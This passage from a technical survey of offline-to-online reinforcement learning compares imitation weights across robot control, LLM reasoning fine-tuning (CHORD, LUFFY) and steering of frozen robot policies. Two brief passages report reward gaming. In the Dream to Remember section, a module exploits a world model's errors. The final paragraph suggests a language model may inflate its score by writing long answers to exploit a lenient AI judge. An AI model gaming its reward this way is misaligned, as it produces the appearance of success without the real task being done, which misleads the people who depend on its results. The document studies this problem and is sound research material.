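The demonstrator's mistakes don't shrink with practice, so keeping the old pull toward the demonstrator starts to hurt performance. In the earlier illustration with random errors, if practice cuts the critic's variance from 0.25 to 0.01, the best share to give the demonstrator falls from 0.20 to 0.01 for the poor one and from 0.96 to 0.50 for the good one.

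Zhang and colleagues therefore set separate weights for the two stages, because a critic trained offline often overestimates the value of actions, while too much cloning online stifles exploration. They lowered the weight from 300 offline to 50 online for moving two cubes, and from 1,000 to 10 for the 3×3 button puzzle. Success with two cubes rose from 51% to 99%, and on a 4×4 puzzle from 17% to 100%. The lower weight doesn't explain all of the improvement, because GoldenStart also rewards the policy for varying its actions during practice. Without that reward, its results on the 4×4 puzzle were similar to those of Flow Q-Learning, which reached only 38%.

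ReBRAC uses a simpler schedule. Tarasov and colleagues switched off the penalty in the critic's target when online training began and gradually halved the penalty on the policy. Without further tuning, the average score on ten maze and robot-hand tasks rose from 55.0 to 91.1.

A schedule fixed in advance can't respond to what the learner finds. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, instead set a weight for each demonstrated action by comparing it with the policy's own action in the same state. Several critics score both actions. If their average scores are $\hat Q_d$ for the demonstrated action and $\hat Q_\pi$ for the policy's, with variances $\sigma_d^2$ and $\sigma_\pi^2$, the weight is

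$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat Q_d - \hat Q_\pi}{\sqrt{\sigma_d^2+\sigma_\pi^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the estimated probability that the demonstrated action is better. Early in training, the critics might score the demonstration at 0.8 and the policy's action at 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, which gives a weight of 0.76. Later the policy's action might score 0.9, with both standard deviations down to 0.05. The weight is then 0.08, so imitation fades without a schedule.

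On a block-stacking task, Zhu and colleagues' approach succeeded in 92% of attempts, compared with 6.4% for an existing method after the same amount of practice. Their formula depends on the learner practising from the start. When the critics are very uncertain, the weight approaches 0.5 whatever the demonstrator's skill, which is reasonable if practice will soon resolve the uncertainty. An offline learner can't correct itself through practice, so uncertainty is a reason for it to imitate more.

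With enough online training, the quality of the original data may hardly matter. In *TeamFlowRL*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cloned flow policies for teams of cooperating agents, then trained them online without constraining them to stay close to the data, limiting only how far each update could move a policy from its previous version. The policies improved on all 51 combinations of task and dataset. In the 15 combinations where the researchers compared the gain with the dataset's average return, the gain was 0.93 percentage points smaller for each additional point of return, with both measured as percentages of the best online result for the task.

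If every policy ended at the same level, one that started a point higher would gain exactly one point less. The slope of 0.93 is close to that, so it doesn't show that good data hinder learning. If clones start near their data's average, a policy from data at 80% of the best result would finish only 3.5 points above one from data at 30%. But the benchmark policies practiced for 50 million steps, which few physical robots could do, and some that started poorly never caught up. In a task where three agents must cover three landmarks, the final score was 111 after expert data and 25 after random data. Zou and colleagues could not explain why weak starts catch up in only some tasks.

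### The drop at the switch

Performance can fall before it rises when online training begins and the pull toward the offline data is weakened. The critic still has its offline errors, and a weaker pull lets the policy act on them before new data can correct them. Removing the pull all at once is riskiest at the start, when the critic is least reliable.

In Bozkurt and colleagues' results for the four-legged Ant with medium-expert data, the policy chosen using the offline estimate scored 47.8 before practice, 19.4 after 160,000 steps and 58.2 after 320,000. Stopping halfway would have left an engineer with a much worse policy than skipping practice. Some drops last longer, as in one large maze in Tarasov and colleagues' tests, where TD3+BC fell from 21.5 to 0.1 and ReBRAC from 47.0 to 39.5.

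Zu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Behavior-Adaptive Q-Learning*, try to soften the change by keeping a clone of the original data as a reference. They multiply each of the critic's updates by

$$w(s,a) = \exp\!\big(-d(s,a)/k\big),$$

where $d$ is the average squared difference between the clone's action and the one in the record, and $k$ is a constant. With $k=1$, an action that differs by 0.2 in every coordinate gets a weight of 0.96, and one that differs by 1 gets 0.37. This keeps unfamiliar actions from upsetting the critic, but it also weakens the evidence that would correct its overestimates. Zu and colleagues partly make up for that by replaying unfamiliar actions more often.

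Over the first 30,000 steps of practice, their method raised CQL's total score on nine datasets from 688 to 702. The whole gain came from two medium-expert datasets, and scores on the other seven fell slightly. With IQL the total rose from 643 to 686, but more than half of that gain came from one dataset whose results varied widely between seeds. Two rival methods that update the critic many times per step lowered CQL's total to 565 and 526. Zu and colleagues ran both without the groups of critics that normally steady them, but the results suggest that fitting a critic hard to a little new data can worsen early performance. The constraint's formula contains only a fixed clone and a fixed constant, so an engineer would have to raise $k$ by hand to relax it, although the paper's abstract describes a constraint that relaxes with experience.

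Practice and testing also use the same limited number of trials. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this trade-off too. Whether practice or testing is the better use of trials depends on the data. On Hopper's random data, the best of Bozkurt and colleagues' 16 candidates scored only 3.8, so testing them all was nearly useless, while practice raised the score of the candidate picked offline from 0.6 to 57.6. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, the best candidate already scored 100 and practice could add nothing.

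The method chooses among candidate policies while it trains them. It trains one policy for 10,000 steps, tests it for another 10,000 and forecasts how good it could become with the remaining budget. If another candidate then looks more promising, the method switches to it. At the end it returns the best version it measured, so a policy that got worse with training doesn't become the final choice. With 160,000 steps in total, the method averaged 85.0, compared with 78.5 for testing alone and 36.7 for spending every step on the policy chosen offline.

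The stepwise procedure can continue once the robot begins to practice. The engineer keeps the tested weight while the first new episodes arrive and compares the critic's predictions with the actual returns. When the gap narrows, the engineer lowers the weight by one step. If the return falls below an agreed minimum, the robot goes back to the last saved policy while the critic continues to learn from the new episodes.

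## The same choice in language models and pretrained robot policies

A language model can practise far more easily than a robot. It can write a new answer to a maths problem in seconds, and a program can check the result. Its developers still have to decide how closely it should copy answers someone else wrote.

For a language model, the state is the question plus the text so far, and an action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to reproduce written answers token by token, so it is behaviour cloning. The demonstrator may be a person or another model, and the answers often include a *reasoning trace*, the working that leads to the result. Many methods also use a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting version, which serves as an anchor.

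That anchor is usually not the demonstrator. If a model trains on someone else's traces under a KL penalty, the traces pull it toward the demonstrator's behavior while the penalty pulls it back toward its own earlier behavior, so a heavier penalty makes it copy the traces less.

Fresh sampling also changes the reason for imitating. When a program can check new answers, the learner doesn't need a critic to score untried actions, so extrapolation error matters much less. Imitation can still help because a model that never solves a problem by itself gets no reward to learn from, and an outside trace can show it a solution.

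### A falling imitation weight

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, trained on outside traces and the model's own answers at the same time. Their method, CHORD, minimises

$$\mathcal L = (1-\mu)\,\mathcal L_{\text{GRPO}} + \mu\,\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}.$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the cloning loss on the traces. The other term comes from *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. The imitation weight $\mu$ runs from 0 to 1, and there is no KL penalty.

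CHORD's first version lowers $\mu$ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 training steps and then holds it there. The appendix gives 30 steps instead of 200, perhaps for a set of runs that lasted only 100. The common practice of cloning first and then switching to reinforcement learning is the special case in which $\mu$ drops from 1 to 0 all at once.

The learner in the maths experiments was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model. The demonstrator was DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model whose traces averaged 6,132 tokens, against 659 for the learner's own answers. Cloning these traces first lowered the learner's accuracy, then raised it above the starting level, then lowered it slightly as the model overfitted. On problems from the AMC, an American maths competition, the score fell from 43.8 to 42.5 after one pass through the traces, so an engineer who stopped there would have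 wrongly concluded that imitation was useless. The best cloned version scored 55.9.

Fixed weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 all did worse than the falling weight, and even 0.02 did not significantly improve on reinforcement learning alone. Zhang, Xie and colleagues suggest that a fixed weight forces the model to maintain two conflicting styles of reasoning.

CHORD's second version keeps $\mu$ at 0.1 but weights each token in a trace by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the learner currently gives that token. The weight is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.01$ and $p=0.99$, so the learner mostly imitates tokens to which it gives a middling probability. Like Luo and colleagues' separate weights for each state, this lets the strength of imitation vary within a dataset. But the weight depends only on $p$, so a mistake in the trace and a good step both get little weight if the learner gives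 their tokens a low probability.

| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 |
| Cloning alone, best version | 55.9 | 15.8 | 15.2 |
| Best clone, then reinforcement learning | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 |
| CHORD, falling weight | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| CHORD, weight for each token | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 |

On the AIME, a harder competition, both versions of CHORD beat the two-stage approach by about 1 to 4 points. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) comes to the opposite conclusion.

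Zhang, Xie and colleagues also tried setting the weight from the learner's average reward $\bar r$, using $\mu=\max(0,\tau-\bar r)$, where $\tau$ is a threshold. On a test of calling software tools, a threshold of 0.5 scored 78.1, against 77.6 for the falling weight and 77.1 for reinforcement learning alone, but a threshold of 0.7 scored only 75.6. When the learner succeeds 60% of the time, the lower threshold has already turned imitation off, while the higher one still gives $\mu=0.1$. The automatic rule therefore still depends on a sensitive setting, the threshold.

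### Imitation that fades question by question

LUFFY, the method that Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) present in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, needs no schedule. For each question, it puts one DeepSeek-R1 trace in a group with seven of the learner's own answers. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If the trace and $k$ of the learner's answers are correct, the trace's advantage is

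$$1-\frac{k+1}{8}=\frac{7-k}{8}.$$

This is 0.875 when the learner fails every time, 0.375 when it succeeds four times and zero when it always succeeds. Imitation is therefore strongest on the questions the learner can't answer.

The rule doesn't need an estimate of the demonstrator's quality, because a program checks each trace. Yan and colleagues discarded traces that failed the check or were very long, which cut the training set from 94,000 questions to 45,000. If a wrong trace had remained, its advantage would have been $-k/8$, so the learner would never have moved toward it. Neither safeguard works when the answers can't be checked.

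The table shows how each part of the method affected the average score on six maths benchmarks, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.5 |
| Reinforcement learning plus an ordinary cloning loss | 40.1 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 |
| Traces added to the group | 44.4 |
| The same, with more weight on unlikely tokens | 47.8 |
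| The same, without GRPO's cap on each update (full LUFFY) | 50.1 |

The ordinary cloning loss made the model worse, which agrees with CHORD's results for fixed weights. Just adding traces to the group didn't help either. In that version, the update multiplies each trace token's influence by $p$, the learner's probability for that token, so the learner barely learns from unlikely tokens, which may be the ones it most needs. LUFFY changes the multiplier to $\gamma p/(p+\gamma)^2$ with $\gamma=0.1$. This raises the multiplier from 0.01 to 0.083 for a token with probability 0.01, and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.090 for a token with probability 0.9. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which reproduces LUFFY as a baseline, also chose $\gamma=0.1$ after trying 0.01 and 0.2.

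CHORD gives the same two tokens weights of 0.01 and 0.09, so the methods differ in how much they learn from surprising tokens. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues tried a rule that favours the least likely tokens, the AMC score was 34.4, compared with 59.7 for $p(1-p)$ in the same test. They argue that traces disrupt an instruction-trained model more because its behaviour is already settled. That can't be the whole explanation, since LUFFY also raised an instruction-trained Qwen model's average score to 40.7, from 35.2 with reinforcement learning alone.

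Outside traces helped most when the model couldn't learn from its own attempts. On a harder set of problems, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded so rarely that its reward collapsed to zero under reinforcement learning alone. With LUFFY, its reward kept improving.

Imitating traces can also hurt performance on subjects the traces don't cover. Cloning followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone at maths, but on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge it averaged 44.8, while reinforcement learning alone averaged 57.3 and LUFFY averaged 57.8.

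### Stronger teachers and weaker learners

Zhang, Xie and colleagues varied the teacher in the tool-calling task, training Llama 3.2 3B on traces from either DeepSeek-R1 or the weaker Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. With reinforcement learning alone, the model scored 77.1.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1 traces | Qwen2.5-72B traces |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 76.1 | 77.7 |
| CHORD, falling weight | 77.6 | 78.1 |
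| CHORD, weight for each token | 78.5 | 78.3 |

The two methods that copy most closely did better with the weaker teacher. Its short answers resembled the learner's own, whereas DeepSeek-R1's long deliberations required the learner to change its style more. However, the differences in results are small, and the teachers differed in both skill and style, so we can't tell from this test how much either one mattered.

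The learner's ability also matters. Cloning 5,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces raised the AMC score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 12 points but lowered that of a 3-billion-parameter version from 33.1 to 22.5. The larger model's figure is the best from a search over settings, which may exaggerate the contrast. Even so, no one could have predicted both results from the quality of the traces alone.

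Newer methods respond to this by measuring the learner. *RASFT* (2026) estimates how solvable each problem is for the model by checking the model's own attempts, and balances the expert's trace against the model's correct answers. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes other methods that set the balance from the correctness or diversity of answers, or from the model's uncertainty. One of them, AMFT, learns the balance by gradient descent, much as Tan and colleagues' method learns TD3+BC's coefficient.

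### Steering a frozen robot policy

In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) freeze a pretrained robot policy that turns random noise into movements, then train a small module to choose the noise. Where possible, they train the module inside a *world model*, a network that predicts what each movement will lead to, while another network judges whether the task has succeeded. Either network can be wrong, so the module may learn movements that appear to succeed in the world model but fail on the real robot. To discourage this, the loss includes a squared-distance penalty like TD3+BC's, with weight $\alpha$, that pulls each action toward the one the frozen policy produces from ordinary random noise. The anchor is therefore the pretrained policy, which was itself cloned from human demonstrations.

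The researchers compared two imitation weights on one simulated task, turning off a light bulb. With $\alpha=0.005$, the module performed poorly outside the world model, which they attribute to shortcuts such as exploiting the model's errors. With $\alpha=0.05$, it learned faster and reached a higher final success rate. They warn that a larger weight could limit exploration and keep the module close to the base policy, but they don't test one. The two training curves therefore support only the claim that too little imitation can hurt performance, and only for this task.

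They used 0.05 for all eight tasks in this simulator. Training on each task separately raised the average success rate from 64% to 80%. They also trained a real robot arm on three tasks entirely in imagination. Its success rate ended an average of 30 percentage points above that of the base policy, which had succeeded in 50–55% of attempts.

For another set of tasks, the world model was too inaccurate to train in. Tharwat and colleagues showed this by replaying recorded action sequences inside it and training policies to imitate the imagined results. Those policies succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, compared with 74.9% for policies trained to imitate the original recordings. On four familiar groups of tasks, the two kinds of policy were within seven percentage points of each other. An engineer could run the same comparison before relying on a world model, although it requires testing the policies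 in the real environment.

On the unfamiliar tasks, the module instead learned from real outcomes, and the researchers set $\alpha$ to zero because there were no imagined rewards to exploit. Average success rose from 10% to 75%. Some imitation remained even with $\alpha=0$, because the frozen base policy still produced every movement. That policy could evidently make most of the right movements but rarely chose them.

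### Labelling robot data by advantage

A robot company's data may mix skilled demonstrations, clumsy ones and the robot's own failures. In $\pi^*_{0.6}$, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe how the company Physical Intelligence trains on all of them. They train a value network on recorded outcomes to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. An action has a high advantage if the task then progresses faster than the network predicted. They label each action "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise, then train the policy to imitate all the actions, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is in use, the policy is given the label "positive".

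As in Russo's formula for cloning successful episodes, the resulting policy multiplies each action's recorded frequency by the ratio of its chance of a positive label to the average chance in that state. The threshold works like an imitation weight. If 40% of the actions in a state are positive, the policy can make an action at most 2.5 times as likely as in the data, and if 10% are positive, the limit is ten times. If all are positive, the method is plain cloning.

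Amin and colleagues set the threshold so that about 30% of the demonstration data counted as positive in pretraining, and usually about 40% of the robot's own attempts did in later training. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they lowered the share to about 10%, because cloning good demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy. Here, engineers weakened imitation because of a known fault in the demonstrations. They chose the shares by judgement and don't report results for other thresholds.

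They trusted human input more. When a person took over to correct the robot, the researchers labelled every corrective action positive, whatever its estimated advantage. This assumes that corrections are always good, although the researchers acknowledge that even experts correct inconsistently. They also labelled every demonstration positive when first adapting the model to a task, which gave slightly better results.

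After the robots practised and the model trained on the new data, successful completions per hour more than doubled for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and failures fell by about half. Much of this gain may come from the new data rather than the advantage labels. A comparison on folding T-shirts and shorts gives better evidence for the labels, because the rival methods used the same robot data. Advantage-weighted regression reached a reasonable success rate but worked more slowly than the method with labels, and a policy-gradient method also fell well short of it. However, advantage-weighted regression started from a model pretrained without the labels, so this comparison also changes more than one thing.

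The labels can reward luck, as filtered cloning can. In later training, the advantage depends partly on what happened over the next 50 steps. In pretraining, it depends on the outcome of the whole episode, which leaves even more room for chance.

### Which offline lessons carry over

The danger of trusting a learned score is the lesson from offline learning that applies most directly here. The steering module had the same problem as an offline policy with a faulty critic, and pulling it more strongly toward familiar actions helped. The language-model experiments also support reducing imitation once the learner gets reliable feedback of its own, since two teams found that a constant cloning loss could be worse than having none.

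The rule of copying better demonstrators more closely rests mostly on analogy here. The two teachers in the experiment differed in style as well as skill, and LUFFY's developers removed the wrong traces before training. Neither study deliberately mixed in bad traces to see how the best weight changes. The offline proofs don't give a value for the weight either, because they rely on repeated states, and two long answers rarely share a state after the first few tokens.

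The full offline problem returns when nobody can check the answers. For medical questions, Zhang, Xie and colleagues used another language model as the judge. CHORD with token weights scored 81.3, compared with 76.8 for reinforcement learning alone, but its answers averaged 1,128 tokens, about twice the length of the demonstrations. If the judge overrates long answers, part of that score is an overestimate that the learner has exploited, as an offline policy exploits its critic's errors. It would then make sense to imitate trusted demonstrations more strongly, even if the learner could sample unlimited new answers.
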